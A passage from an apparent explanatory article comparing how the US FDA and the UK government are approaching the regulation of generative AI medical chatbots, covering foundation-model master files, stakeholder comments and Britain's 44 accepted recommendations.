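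The FDA is already running a small pilot, TEMPO, in which companies can collect data from real use without the authorisation normally required before sale, according to MedTech Dive. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by phone. The pilot could show whether companies find and report failures when they have to prove less before sale.

### Confidential files on foundation models

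A chatbot maker may know little about the foundation model it bought. The FDA therefore asks whether the model's developer should be able to send confidential information directly to the agency in a Foundation Model Device Master File. With the developer's permission, chatbot makers could then refer to the file in their own submissions without seeing all its contents.

The file could describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care and its results for different groups of patients. It could also include a commitment to notify customers of updates, which would help makers know when to repeat their tests. The FDA would not be approving the model for any use, and each maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe.

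The scheme would be voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A developer of a general-purpose model may see little reason to prepare a file for a few medical customers. Innolitics suggests that a file could attract customers by making their FDA reviews easier. Even if a developer prepared one, hospitals and independent auditors would not automatically see it. They would have to trust that the FDA had read it carefully, or ask the developer for the same information under a contract.

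### What the comments asked for

The FDA accepted comments until 19 October. It received more than 500, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, health-care providers and device companies.

The Chamber supports the two risk scales but doesn't want them to become an unofficial system of device classes. It argues that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design products around the rules instead of the risks. Europe's device classes already give makers an incentive to leave out useful safety advice. The Chamber asks for requirements that rise gradually with risk and for worked examples from different areas of medicine.

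The Chamber also opposes treating products as riskier just because patients use them. It would judge risk by what comes between the output and a medical decision. A tool that prepares questions for a future appointment is less dangerous than one that recommends an immediate change of medicine. That distinction is fair, but many patient-facing chatbots have no clinician between the advice and the patient's decision. The maker should have to show that such a safeguard exists and works before it counts in the product's favour.

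In an earlier dispute, the device industry group AdvaMed also argued that new rules were unnecessary because the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology thought the agency needed to update its approval routes (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). AdvaMed's position is easier to defend for a narrow product such as UpDoc than for a chatbot that responds freely to anything a patient says.

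*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that health-care provider groups want developers to be accountable for the safety and performance of these products, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. The cataract example supports this argument, since one clinic sees about 20 relevant emergencies a year, while a developer supplying 50 clinics could learn from 1,000. But the developer can't see what happens to patients after the conversation unless the clinics share that information. England's two clinical-safety standards already divide the work between developers and providers in this way, and the FDA has asked how to divide monitoring in the US.

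The American Hospital Association submitted its recommendations on the final day, according to AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026). In response to an earlier FDA request about monitoring AI devices, the association had asked the agency to focus on higher-risk products and address hospitals' shortages of infrastructure and resources, 24x7 reported. If the FDA accepts less evidence before sale without addressing those shortages, it could shift the work of checking a product from the companies that earn money from it to hospitals that can't afford to do it.

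The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, also wants oversight to depend on risk, according to its *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine*. At the earlier advisory committee meeting, the association's Frederick Chen asked developers to disclose their data sources, training methods and known biases. He also called for thorough validation and monitoring after sale. A doctor can't judge when to distrust a product without knowing where it tends to fail. Confidential master files would give this information to the FDA but not to the doctors using the product.

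Consumer advocates have proposed the strictest approach. Robert Steinbrook of Public Citizen told the same meeting that some generative AI devices should be presumed to belong in Class III, the highest US risk class, or go through new, more rigorous routes, according to an FDA summary. His approach would make companies prove safety, usually with clinical trials, before patients bear the risk. It would also delay products that might be better than the care people now get. It makes most sense for chatbots that act without a clinician and could cause irreversible harm.

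The FDA's paper can't provide the wider oversight that the patient group Generation Patient wants, because it covers only medical devices.

### Britain's 44 recommendations

The UK set up a separate body to advise on new rules. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its 44 recommendations on 10 September, after a call for evidence, public discussions, and meetings with professionals, industry and groups that policymakers seldom hear from. The government accepted all of them on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). The response includes initial steps for each recommendation and the government's first priorities.

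The Commission had a wider remit than the FDA's paper. It considered accountability, transparency, clinical practice, how organisations govern AI, and assurance across the health system, as well as medical devices. This breadth is useful for a chatbot because the cataract patient's safety depends on the product, the nurse who reads the alert and the hospital that staffs the eye line, and device law directly governs only the product.

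Accepting a recommendation does not change the law, so makers of Class I software still declare conformity themselves. Staged authorisation would be a bigger change for many British chatbots than for American ones, because no regulator currently makes a decision about them that it could divide into stages. The government would have to carry out its plan to move more software into higher classes, or create a new form of permission, before it could stage their authorisation.

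### What the two countries have yet to decide

Both governments want rules that can adapt as the technology changes, and both have considered the role of others besides the manufacturer. The FDA has asked what clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and standards bodies should do after a product goes on sale, while the UK Commission's remit included hospital governance. Both governments also have commercial aims. The FDA links its paper to the Trump administration's goal of bringing medical products to market faster, and the UK government wants to make the NHS the world's most AI-enabled health system and attract investment to the country. These aims create pressure to accept tests that are quick and cheap to run, though they don't rule out strict testing.

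The UK is further along politically because its government has committed to a set of recommendations, while the FDA has only asked questions. Neither step sets a pass mark for the cataract chatbot or places a new legal duty on makers of general-purpose chatbots.

Covington says formal policy in the US could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later. In the meantime, it approved the first change control plans case by case. If it handles chatbots the same way, the first companies to seek clearance will help decide what counts as enough evidence. The public may then have to work out the FDA's standards from summaries as brief as UpDoc's.
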